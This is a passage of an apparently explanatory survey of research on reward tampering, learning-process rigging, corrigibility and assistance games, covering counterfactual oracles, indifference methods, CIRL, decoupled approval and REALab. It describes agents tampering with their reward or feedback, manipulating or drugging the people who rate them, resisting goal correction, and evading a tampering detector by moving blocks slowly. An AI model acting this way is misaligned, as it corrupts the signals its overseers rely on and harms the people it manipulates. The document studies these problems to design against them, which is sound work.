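The agent may also rely on beliefs it cannot check. In the gridworld, a counterfactual agent that wrongly believes its parents agree will ask the father and average 2.45 by the mother's standard, just as the standard agent did. It cannot discover this mistake from any single conversation.

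Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by occasionally making the imagined situation real. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system, does this. Its designers leave some of its answers unread, chosen at random, and score only those, so the system cannot gain by giving an answer that changes its reader's behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues regard this as a version of their own method. It works for an oracle because little is lost when an answer goes unread. Running a household or a company under the default policy on randomly chosen days would be much harder.

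The problem of defining "asking" and "parent" remains, and here the definitions must cover events that never take place. Even "doing nothing" needs a definition. If the engineers switch on an expensive machine and it sits silent, they will probably assume it is broken, and they may then write something different in the envelope than if they had never built it.

The biggest drawback is that people can no longer correct the agent in the ordinary way, a problem Armstrong saw in an earlier version of the idea. Suppose the people responsible for the envelope change their minds before the hour is up. The agent follows the new instruction only if they would also have changed their minds with the agent switched off. If they changed their minds because they saw the agent behaving badly, it keeps to the old instruction. It treats this justified correction like a message obtained by bribery, because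 its own behaviour caused both.

Armstrong thought that nobody could tell from a causal graph alone whether people were learning from an AI or being manipulated by it. The 2020 paper accepts that designers must therefore settle a great deal rigorously in advance. That gives up much of the advantage of having a person in the loop.

The evidence for the method is a short proof and a test in a gridworld with 36 states. Everitt and colleagues warn that the method can require a lot of computation, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the full construction in a larger system.

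### Repairing a process by algebra

A process can also be made unriggable without a counterfactual. In an appendix, Armstrong and colleagues start from the default policy's expected reward function, then correct the learned reward after every action so that no action can shift its average.

For each partial history h and action a, the correction T(ha) is the expected reward function the agent already has at h, minus the average of the expected reward functions that ρ would lead to if the agent took a and then followed the default. Adding T(ha) to whatever the agent learns after a removes only the part due to its choice of action and keeps what it learns from the observation itself.

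For example, suppose the child is 60% sure that the mother would say "banker" and 50% sure that the father would, and the default is to ask the mother. The starting average is 0.6R_B + 0.4R_D. Asking the father would give an average of 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D, so the correction for asking him is 0.1R_B − 0.1R_D.

| History | Original reward function | Repaired reward function | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the mother, hears "banker" | R_B | R_B | 10 |
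| Asks the mother, hears "doctor" | R_D | R_D | 1 |
| Asks the father, hears "banker" | R_B | 1.1R_B − 0.1R_D | 10.9 |
| Asks the father, hears "doctor" | R_D | 0.1R_B + 0.9R_D | 1.9 |

Asking either parent is now worth 6.4 on average, so the child has no reason to prefer the mother. But if it asks the father and he says "banker", its new goal slightly penalises any success as a doctor, a penalty neither parent recommended. The appendix has a starker case, in which one action always teaches the agent R, and another teaches it R or R′ with equal probability. With the first action as the default, the repair turns the second action's two results into 3/2 R − ½R′ and ½R + ½R′. These average R, as required, but 3/2 R − ½R′ penalises the agent for scoring well on R′. The weights always sum to 1, but some can be negative, and the corrections can add up over many rounds.

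The proof guarantees only that the repaired process is unriggable. In the gridworld with independent answers, the process is already unriggable, so every correction is zero. The agent still asks the father because he is nearer, and loses as much by the mother's standard as it did without the repair. The repair works when both parents would say "doctor" and the default is to ask the mother. Taking the money without asking then leads to the reward function R_D, under which the money is worthless, so the agent goes for the stethoscope. Armstrong and colleagues report no experiment with this repair, and they don't suggest how a designer who has to approve the agent's goals should interpret the negative weights.

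### Stratification and indifference

Armstrong's first version of the counterfactual idea was stratification. Suppose an AI will read a piece of paper in an hour to learn which of two goals it has, and can overwrite the paper before then. Armstrong divides the possible worlds into two groups, or strata, according to what the paper would say if the AI did nothing. The AI scores its plans by the corresponding goal in each group, then averages the two scores, weighted by each group's probability. Overwriting the paper doesn't move any world from one group to the other, so the AI gains nothing by it. Armstrong argued for this with diagrams and examples rather than a theorem. In 2017 he replaced stratification with the counterfactual construction, which he considered equivalent.

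One of his examples shows why the groups must be defined by what *would* have happened. Suppose the AI keeps the two goals' probabilities fixed but scores each goal only in the futures where the paper actually names it. The AI can then buy a lottery ticket and plan to write down the first goal if the ticket wins and the second if it loses. The AI is rich in every future that counts towards the first goal, so the plan scores very well. Under stratification, the ticket is equally unlikely to win in both groups, so the plan is worth no more than an ordinary lottery ticket.

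Stratification is one of a family of techniques called indifference methods, which remove an agent's interest in whether some event happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke collected several of these methods and proved results about them. The robot that imagines checking every ID uses one, so people's real decisions no longer control it, but another of their methods keeps some of that control.

In this version, called a causal counterfactual, a drink counts only if a person checked the visitor's ID. It earns a reward if the ID was valid and a penalty if it was not. People check one visitor in a hundred at random, so the robot can't affect who is checked. Unless the robot has just been fined, it can't tell which visitors count, so it treats each one as though they might. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that it again serves only visitors it believes are adults. The drawback is a weak signal, because 99%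 of drinks earn no reward or penalty.

A related result shows that designers can make an agent behave as if an event were impossible by giving it a fixed reward whenever the event happens, whatever it has done. The agent's actions can't change its reward in those futures, so it plans only for the others. If the robot's reward is constant whenever nobody checks the ID, it acts as if somebody always will. Both results require an event whose probability the agent can't change.

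The best-known indifference method is compensation. Suppose the designers want the agent to maximise R until some time t, and R′ from then on. Without compensation, the agent would prepare for the change in whatever way paid best, or try to prevent it. So at the moment of the change the designers give it a one-off payment:

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the agent could have expected if it had gone on maximising R, and V(R′) is what it now expects under R′. If a child expected 10 from the goal of being a banker and now expects 1 from the goal of being a doctor, the compensatory reward is 10 − 1 = 9. Before the change, the child expects 10 whether or not a parent makes it a doctor, so it has no reason to avoid the parent. After the change, it can no longer affect the compensatory reward, so it does its best as a doctor. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, in general, the agent is optimal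 for R before the change and for R′ after it.

They also point out that the agent has no reason to protect the rule that provides the compensatory reward, since it would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest setting the compensatory reward slightly too high, by leaving a small fraction of V(R′) in the agent's total, so that the agent has a weak reason to keep the rule.

Indifference does not make an agent cooperative. A child that expects full compensation would burn its medical textbooks to save a little on heating, since a lower V(R′) only increases the compensation. Armstrong and O'Rourke present indifference as a step towards agents that actively help people improve their goals.

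### Reward tampering in causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues reach similar designs by drawing graphs. In a causal influence diagram, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. The agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward, though such a path shows only that an incentive is possible. If every path from that thing to a reward passes through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to get better information.

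Their running example is a gridworld where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The grid stores the reward function as two tiles, one for rocks and one for diamonds. Each holds +1 or −1 and flips when the agent steps on it. The function wrongly rewards rocks at first, and visiting the user's square corrects it to reward only diamonds. A standard agent sets both tiles to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. In the diagram, the incentive to do this appears as a path from the agent's action through the stored reward function to its later rewards.

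One solution is to score all future states by the reward function the agent has now. If the agent foresees that its reward function may change, it will avoid the user to keep collecting rocks, as the delivery robot avoided its user. If it plans as though the present function will last, it neither avoids the user nor seeks out the tiles. The commenter who proposed leaving a process riggable and removing the incentive had this second kind of agent in mind. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce such an agent. Its weakness is that it doesn't protect its reward function either, so it may flip a tile by accident because the shortest route crosses it, or put itself in a position where it can't achieve its next goal.

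Their other solution is uninfluenceable learning, and they describe two kinds. A direct learner treats what the user says as evidence about a fixed goal the user already has. A counterfactual learner instead uses the reward function that would have resulted from a safe default policy. Its diagram contains two copies of the world, one real and one imagined, and the reward function from the imagined copy scores the real states. In the example, the default policy walks to the user and stays there. The agent can predict that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

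The direct learner needs a model of how the user's statements, including those it has tampered with, relate to the user's true goal. The designers have to supply this model, because the agent never observes the true goal and so can't check the model against it. The counterfactual learner avoids this requirement. Under a safe default policy nobody tampers with the statements, so a simple rule that treats them as accurate is enough.

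The 2019 version of the report, which Armstrong and colleagues cite, discusses these designs under the heading of feedback tampering. It adds an expert, who tells the agent which items the user wants, and a fool, who approves of everything. An agent that believes whatever it hears usually does best by asking the fool. A counterfactual agent whose default policy stays in the left half of the map, where it can reach only the expert, uses the expert's answer even if it has met the fool.

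The 2019 version concludes that counterfactual agents have no incentive to tamper with feedback. The final version of 2021 makes a weaker claim, that the only thing such an agent may want from the reward function is for it to be more informative about its imagined counterpart. The claim also depends on three explicit assumptions:

- The reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. This would be false if, for example, other people could read it and decided on that basis whether to cooperate with the agent.
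- The rewards depend only on the state of the world, not on the reward function in force at the time.
- The reward function reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change it just to learn from the user's reaction.

Even with all three, an agent's incentive to seek information can be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to find out what they want. The counterfactual construction doesn't rule this out, because the interrogation doesn't change the correct answer.

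These arguments use diagrams and worked examples rather than trained agents, and they fit the 2020 theory closely. Armstrong showed informally that the two formalisms can be translated into each other, with the user's true goal in the diagrams becoming part of the unknown environment. In a comment there, Ryan Carey extended his comparison with drug trials, suggesting that an uninfluenceable process is like a drug that has no effect on any individual patient, not just no effect on average.

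Neither formalism's counterfactual protects the reward function's input. The 2019 version describes an agent that can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds over the camera it shares with its reward function. Even if the agent has correctly worked out that the user wants diamonds, it gets the most reward by covering the camera and standing next to the goal area. Everitt and Hutter propose applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera's picture, because the agent knows that the diamonds are fake. The designers then have to find the concept of a diamond inside the agent's model of the world, which people may be unable to read.

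## Treating human feedback as evidence about a fixed goal

The direct learner that Everitt and colleagues describe treats whatever its user says as evidence about a goal the user already has. An assistance game builds the same idea into a game played by a person and a machine. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the rule that assigns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the version that most later arguments refer to.

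"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" aims to fix two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that the robot adopts the person's goal as its own. If a robot learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch the coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. The second is that the robot learns by watching an expert do a job efficiently, which is a poor way to teach. Someone who wants the robot to take over would do better to explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is.

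The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which is drawn at the start of the game from a prior that both players know and then stays fixed. Only the person sees θ. In each round, both players observe the state, act, and see what the other did. The machine doesn't observe the reward, so it has to learn about θ from what the person does.

### Paperclips and staples

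In the paper's worked example, a person wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and the robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The person moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects expert behaviour takes two staples to mean that θ is below one half, and 0.25 on average. It then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that they are indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person therefore loses 0.02 on their own move and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the optimal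 solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot interprets the move accordingly. The shared reward already makes teaching worthwhile, so the designers didn't have to reward it separately.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tried a larger version on a grid. A simulated person steered the robot for half the episode, and the robot acted alone for the other half, starting from a random square. The simulated person either acted as an expert, going straight to the best area and staying there, or gave an instructive tour of several good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot learned more from the tour on all three measures, including the reward it lost by acting on its estimate.

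The results also depended on how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be. The robot learned nothing from the tour if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfect behaviour it couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that would produce the same path. The best results came from an assumption in between. The experiment is evidence about teaching, not about rigging, because the robot only watched during the learning phase and couldn't affect what it was shown. The theory also assumes that the players can agree on a joint strategy beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible with real people.

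### Why an optimal player has nothing to rig

In May 2020, Armstrong argued in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that a prior over preferences is of little use on its own, because nearly all the difficulty lies in the rule for updating it. Rohin Shah, who was then preparing a paper on assistance games, replied in the comments that an optimal player of such a game cannot rig what it learns. The game fixes θ before the machine acts, so the learning is uninfluenceable and the machine's beliefs obey conservation of expected evidence.

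Shah thought that rigging comes from splitting the machine into two parts. One part, the estimator, updates its probabilities for the reward functions by a fixed rule and uses them to score each episode. The other part, the actor, has an accurate model of the world, and its designers train it to get a high score from the estimator. The actor will learn to mislead the estimator because its model includes information that the estimator lacks.

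Suppose one person in ten really wants a certain drug. Giving it is worth 10 to someone who wants it and −10 to anyone else. People answer truthfully if the machine asks them beforehand whether they want it, but anyone who has already had the drug says "yes".

| Design | Expected answer after drugging the person | Conclusion drawn from a "yes" | Value of asking first | Value of drugging first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
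| Actor with a separate estimator that trusts every answer | certainly "yes" | the person wants the drug | 1 | 10 |
| Single agent that knows what the drug does to answers | certainly "yes" | none | 1 | −8 |
| Single agent that wrongly thinks drugged people answer truthfully | "yes" one time in ten | the person wants the drug | 1 | −8 |

The agent in the last row has a false model of people, but it doesn't rig. It uses the same false model to predict the answer and to interpret it, so it doesn't expect the drug to produce a convenient "yes". If an agent doesn't realise that its actions affect what people say, it has no reason to act to cause that effect, and if it does, it discounts what they say. Shah accepted that an agent with a false model can still go badly wrong. It might give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, hear them ask for more, and conclude that it should keep supplying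 it.

In an assistance game, the delivery robot would also gain nothing by forcing its user to say "home delivery". The user's goal is already fixed, and forced words are not evidence of it because the robot caused them, not the goal.

The career gridworld is not yet an assistance game, because nothing in it says which career is really right for the child. The designers would have to add that fact and specify how reliably the parents' answers reflect it. Suppose each parent is right with probability r, the two careers are equally likely to be right, and the child may question only one parent. Under the gridworld's rules, asking the father is then worth 5.5r − 0.3, against 4.9 for choosing banking at once, so the child asks only if r is above about 95%. The threshold is this high because the reward for banking is ten times that for the other career. This agent may also skip the question, but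 it does so because the answer is too unreliable to justify the walk, not because it is trying to keep an attractive goal available.

Shah limited his claim to optimal policies and to the game as written. He thought it unclear what the machine would do if a person's wants changed halfway through an episode, which the game rules out.

### Armstrong's reply

Armstrong replied with a post, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. In the discussion below it, he pointed out that a process can look like a prior with an update rule and still be riggable. In his example, the rule is to start at even odds on cake and death, then accept what the programmer says. A machine that can force the programmer to say "death" can predict the answer, yet the rule keeps the odds even until the programmer speaks. The rule is therefore a fixed estimator of the kind Shah had warned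 about, so the example doesn't refute him, but a designer could easily use such a rule by mistake.

His main objection concerned the rule that links what people do to what they want, which he called the bridging assumption. Someone who keeps returning to a restaurant for the Sichuan hot pot and recommends it to friends probably likes the dish. But if the customer owes money to the mobster who owns the place and sometimes cooks there, the visits are very little evidence of that. They are also weaker evidence, for different reasons, if the owner is the customer's boss, child or lover. The designers have to supply an understanding of such circumstances somehow.

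*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that observing people's behaviour is not enough to determine their preferences. Someone who always makes staples may like them and choose well, or dislike them and choose as badly as possible, and the behaviour is the same in both cases.

Assistance games usually assume that the person knows the reward function and acts on it more or less rationally. Armstrong asked what a machine would conclude under this assumption if it discovered that people normally refuse heroin when asked, but normally say "yes" if someone has already given it to them. It must find a reward function that makes both answers correct. One candidate is that heroin is bad for people whom the machine asked beforehand and good for people who received it by force. If the machine finds this plausible, its best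 policy is to force heroin on people without asking. The actor is then maximizing the reward that the estimator inferred, without having manipulated the estimator. The machine can reach this conclusion without injecting anyone, because its reward function must explain the second answer as soon as the machine can predict that answer.

Armstrong showed that ordinary reward functions have the same form as this contrived-sounding one. Food, for example, has value to someone who is hungry but not to someone who is full. An operation may be good only if the patient consents, so a machine that expects the operation to help has a reason to obtain consent. Such conditions are common, so the designers can't simply ban reward functions that contain them.

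Armstrong had found a related problem two years earlier, in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. Suppose a machine can take a manipulative first action, after which the person pursues one goal instead of another. The machine can treat the two goals as halves of a single compound reward function, with the first action determining which half applies, so that it is only learning a fact. But multiplying either half by any positive number leaves the person's predicted behaviour unchanged, so watching the person can't show which half is worth more. The machine's prior determines that, and so whether the machine manipulates the person. Armstrong considered rescaling the halves so that neither is more attractive, but he saw no natural way to decide which reward functions count as compound. A reader added that the CIRL game may have no room for manipulation, since both players observe the whole state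 of the world, and that state leaves out whatever a drug, for example, would change inside the person.

Armstrong's hardest case is strawberries. A person feels sick at the thought of eating them, but the machine has correctly predicted that they would become the person's favourite food after a few tries. Most of us would let the machine argue mildly for a taste. We wouldn't let it force heroin on anyone, though the heroin case has the same structure, and we wouldn't want it to stop people's tastes from ever changing. Armstrong thought that forcing and arguing might be almost the same thing for a sufficiently powerful AI, so the designers would have to put our judgement of the difference into the bridging assumption.

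Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, defended the cooperative game, arguing that the person plays too and can tell the machine not to give them heroin. Armstrong agreed that this makes the game slightly safer than passive inverse reinforcement learning, but he expected the advantage to vanish for a superintelligent machine. Such a machine could predict what the person would say in every situation, and its behavior would depend entirely on how it interpreted those predictions.

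Armstrong and Shah ended up closer than their posts suggest. Armstrong noted that he had misunderstood Shah's point, and he agreed that a machine cannot rig its learning if its prior and update rule cover only things it cannot influence. Shah agreed that one can describe any behaviour as maximising a complicated enough reward function, and that updating on the assumption that people are rational would probably be unsafe. He called the strawberry case "a challenge that assistance games don't even come close to addressing". He claimed only that rigging should not be blamed for a bad result from an optimal player, not that writing down an assistance game makes a machine safe.

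That distinction helps designers look for the error in the prior and the model of the person, but the harm to someone the machine has injected with heroin is the same either way.

### Is there a fact to learn?

Both sides assumed that a machine can learn a fixed goal only if such a goal exists, and Armstrong had questioned this in October 2017. His *Learning values, or defining them?* compares two uncertain questions. Whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars has a definite answer, even if nobody ever finds out. Whether Argentina properly beat England at the 1986 World Cup has no definite answer, because Diego Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. We know all the relevant facts, but the answer depends on what we mean by winning.

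He thought human values are more like the football match. Researchers who believe in a true reward function will see flaws in their method as errors to reduce, when they should ask whether the method is a good *definition* of what people value. He recommended asking this even to those who think a true reward function exists, since it is hard to converge on something nobody has defined.

The discussion under *Uninfluenceable learning agents* had already divided along these lines earlier that year. The commenter who held that long-run preferences emerge only through reflection imagined an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist, for whom the commenter gave Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell as examples, sees no reason to consider any learning process that doesn't treat human values as settled at the start. The pessimist answers that a model in which final values cause behaviour will learn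 the wrong values.

The commenter then separated narrow values, such as having a nice time now or staying in control of one's AI systems, from ambitious values about the long-run future of the universe. Inverse reinforcement learning could plausibly recover many narrow values. People reach their ambitious values at the end of reflection, so those values can't have caused the behaviour a machine observes today. A person's brain causes both the behaviour and, eventually, the ambitious values.

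The participant who thought that values are already implicit in the brain's workings granted that the same brain can be interpreted as pursuing many different goals, but expected some form of Occam's razor to pick out the interpretation we would accept as correct. Mindermann and Armstrong reject that hope in the title of their paper, "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents." Asked why people would otherwise care what reflection concludes, the first commenter answered that caring about it is a narrow value that a person can have now.

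The same commenter thought that trusting the reflection makes learning ambitious values almost redundant, since we could ask the reflective process directly which action the AI should take. Armstrong thought the cooperative game was free of bias "in principle, but not in practice". That fits his later agreement with Shah that the proof holds if θ exists and the model of the person is right, but can't establish either condition.

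### People who don't yet know what they want

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) keeps the goal fixed but drops the assumption that the person knows it. It models a person choosing repeatedly among options whose average rewards are fixed but unknown. In each round the person requests an option, the robot decides which one to carry out, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees the requests but not the rewards.

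Suppose a robot arranges someone's desk each morning. The usual layout is always tolerable, and a new one is better on most days. If the person first tries the new layout on a bad day, they may go back to the usual one and keep requesting it. A robot that assumes people know what they like will provide the most requested layout, so neither of them learns that the new one is usually better. Chan and colleagues proved that such a pair can stay stuck this way forever.

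A better robot keeps trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise gives the person what they request most. This eventually works for anyone who most often requests whatever has pleased them most so far. The best learners are not always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure does poorly alone, but if every result is either good or bad, the robot can infer from each request exactly how the last round went. It can then do as well as if it had observed the rewards itself.

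This robot deliberately influences the person's opinions, but it can't influence the reward, because the value of each option is fixed before the first round. This gives a third position in the 2017 dispute, that there are facts about what will please someone before they form an opinion about it. The model also works well for the strawberry example. But if the reward stands for felt pleasure, the robot has just as much reason to try giving the person heroin, so the model doesn't capture Armstrong's distinction.

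The more recent *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) asks how much a machine can learn by watching such a person, for example a viewer who is still discovering which films they like. If we know only that the viewer's choices become nearly optimal on average, a predictor can identify the best choice by guessing whatever the viewer chose last. But no method is guaranteed to recover the whole reward function, because a viewer who settles on thrillers may like them ten times as much as comedies or only slightly more. If the viewer's choices stay noisy in a known way, with better films chosen more often, and their estimates of their own tastes converge on the truth, a predictor can work out from the frequencies how much more they like one film than another. An assistant needs to know this whenever it must act while still uncertain. The child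 in the gridworld, for instance, takes the money at even odds only because banking pays so much more.

Other recent papers still assume that the person knows the goal, but make the games larger or more exact. Earlier work typically used small gridworlds with ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10^400. That weakens the complaint that assistance games work only in toy settings, though the game still draws the person's goal at the start and assumes a human policy that depends on it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also assumes the person fully knows the objective, and stresses that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's entire strategy. This is also true in the paperclip game, where choosing one of each implies a value of exactly 0.5 if the person acts as an expert,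 but anything from 0.45 to 0.55 if the person acts as a teacher.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues come closest to studying a goal that changes. A person and an assistant play many rounds, and the person's preference may differ from one round to the next. The assistant sees only the person's actions. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for this repeated game, measured against the best joint strategy in hindsight. The guarantees apply when the sequence of preferences is settled before play begins, so the assistant can't affect it. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally in the adaptive case, where later preferences may respond to earlier rounds, as when an assistant talks someone into trying strawberries.

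## Changing how feedback is collected and how the agent is trained

The counterfactual method and the assistance game both prevent steering by changing what the agent counts as its goal. Designers can also keep the same goal and change how the agent learns from feedback. Suppose a personal assistant learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user hooked on games, the user becomes easier to please and the ratings go up. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) asked in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* how an agent can still pursue the intended goal when it can influence every channel through which people describe that goal.

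Their method uses approval instead of reward. A supervisor scores an action by how good it seems overall, including its later consequences, so the agent can choose the action with the best score without planning ahead. Ordinarily, the agent takes an action and receives a score for that action. If the action also disturbs the scoring, the agent attributes the resulting change in score to the action. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

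If an agent described each action to its supervisor and waited for a score before acting, even a tampering action would get an uncorrupted score, because the tampering wouldn't have happened yet. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait.

### Why the corruption cancels

Let δ(s, k) be the honest score for action k in state s, and let c be the amount by which the agent's behaviour has shifted the score it sees. A policy-gradient method stores the policy as a set of adjustable numbers θ. After asking about k, it changes them by

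θ ← θ + α · (δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here α is a small step size, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. The higher the score, the harder the update pushes in that direction. The average update, leaving out α, is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into a product because c depends on the action taken, and the agent drew k independently of that action. The final factor is the sum of ∇π(k | s) over all actions, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The average update is therefore the one the agent would have made from honest scores.

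One of the paper's examples has two actions. The supervisor honestly gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second, but the second adds 10 to whatever score the agent sees. Suppose the policy currently chooses each half the time, and θ is the log-odds of tampering. The agent then meets four equally likely cases:

| Action taken | Action asked about | Score seen | Push towards tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
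| honest | honest | 1 | −0.5 |
| honest | tampering | 0 | 0 |
| tampering | honest | 11 | −5.5 |
| tampering | tampering | 10 | +5 |

The average push is −0.25, the same as honest scores would give. An agent that always asks about the action it takes gets only the pushes in the top and bottom rows, which average +2.25, so it learns to tamper. The large pushes in the last two rows cancel only on average, so the agent may need many samples before the small honest signal becomes clear.

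The proof assumes that corruption shifts every score by the same amount, whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise only their own scores. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. Suppose the agent has two actions, and tampering is truly worth 1 less than the alternative but adds 10 to the score when the question is about tampering. If the policy tampers with probability p, the average update towards tampering is p(1 − p)(10p − 1), which is positive only if p is above one in ten. Without decoupling it is 9p(1 − p), which is always positive. So in this example decoupling still protects an agent that rarely tampers to begin with. They suspected that something like this holds generally, but left the proof to others.

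Some assumption about corruption is unavoidable. If tampering replaced every score with the same constant, the agent would have nothing to learn from.

The method also needs accurate approval, so the supervisor has to foresee where an action would lead, even for actions the agent never takes.

### REALab

In the parent gridworld, the agent could choose whom to ask but couldn't change what anyone would say. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator in which the agent can change the feedback itself. The agent walks around a three-dimensional room collecting apples, and there is no protected reward channel. The simulator stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks in the same room. The agent reads this number from the blocks' positions, so pushing or carrying a block changes it. Moving one block of the pair corrupts only the next reading, like a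 passing bias in a user's answer, while moving the other corrupts all later readings, like a lasting change in what the user wants.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple is worth 10. The large apple is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking it ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues recorded the true return, which is the score from the apples, and the share of episodes with tampering. They counted an episode as tampered with if the number in the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the number written there.

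| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a protected reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

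The last agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is roughly the rate of accidental bumps. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate. Most of the improvement over standard training came from approval alone, which cut tampering from 78% to 18% with the policy gradient. Agents with ordinary approval tampered when collecting apples took them right next to a block, but didn't otherwise go looking for blocks. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

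The detector was a neural network trained to recognise tampering, and it ended the episode when it estimated the probability of tampering at more than 50%. It caught every case of tampering by an agent that had trained without it. An agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In a second task, every approval agent tampered in 3% of episodes or fewer, with or without decoupling, so the results provide little evidence about its effect. The approver in that task had learned to avoid tampering, whereas the approver in the main task ignored it. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions. The decoupled policy-gradient agent reached 80% of the approver's return in all of them, while the ordinary policy-gradient agent did so in 35%.

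No person gave feedback in any of these experiments. The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. The REALab results are averages of only two training runs per agent. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent can solve the tasks without noticing the blocks, whereas a real assistant has to deal with the person who rates it. They also had to adjust the blocks' positions because agents never discovered tampering when the blocks were too far away. They therefore offer REALab as a unit test. A design that fails it is likely to fail in the real world, but a design that passes may still fail there.

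### When the algorithm acts on an incentive

Decoupled Q-learning needs one more component. When Uesato and colleagues left it out in the two-action example, the agent often learned to tamper, although the feedback was the same. Across 100 training runs, the full version favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs. This happened in 15% of runs without the component and in none with ordinary approval.

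This happens because the policy changes during training. At each step, the agent independently draws the action it takes and the action it asks about. But when the policy favours tampering, the agent tampers more and asks about tampering more, so questions about tampering tend to coincide with inflated scores. The remedy is to make larger updates for questions the agent was unlikely to ask.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found the same effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, which studies learners that can do better by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender that has to predict clicks can become more accurate by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger et al. call such an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it weren't there.

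In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating costs it ½ in the current round and adds 1 to its reward in the next. It is trained to maximize only its reward in the current round, so it should always defect. A simple policy-gradient agent did, but in three out of five runs, a Q-learning agent with the same objective kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so it gets rewards near 0 when it cooperates, while an agent that usually defects gets −½ when it defects. Q-learning therefore credits the current action with reward that came from the previous one.

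Population-based training also led learners to act on the incentive. It trains many copies of a learner side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that cooperate score better and survive, so selection favors foresight even though the designers left it out of each learner. Krueger and colleagues also saw this in a task where the learner had to guess two random numbers that were both zero on average, and guessing above ½ for one made the other easier to predict next time. With ordinary training, learners guessed the true average, but with large populations they often guessed above ½.

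Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from each investment. It brought the results of both tests close to normal, although in one setting with ten learners the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a simulated news service, population-based training made predictions more accurate and changed the readership and its interests faster. Context swapping didn't help there.

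The algorithm also matters in an example Armstrong uses to show why an arbitrary learning process suits Monte Carlo methods but not Q-learning. A robot can cook or clean, and a lever sets which job counts. The best plan is to cook two pizzas and then set the lever to cooking, purely so that the pizzas count. A Monte Carlo learner can find this plan because it scores the pizzas by the lever's final setting. A Q-learner would credit each pizza as it is cooked, so it would gain nothing by setting the lever afterwards. It would still have a reason to set the lever first and then cook, so crediting each step removes only the incentive to revalue past work.

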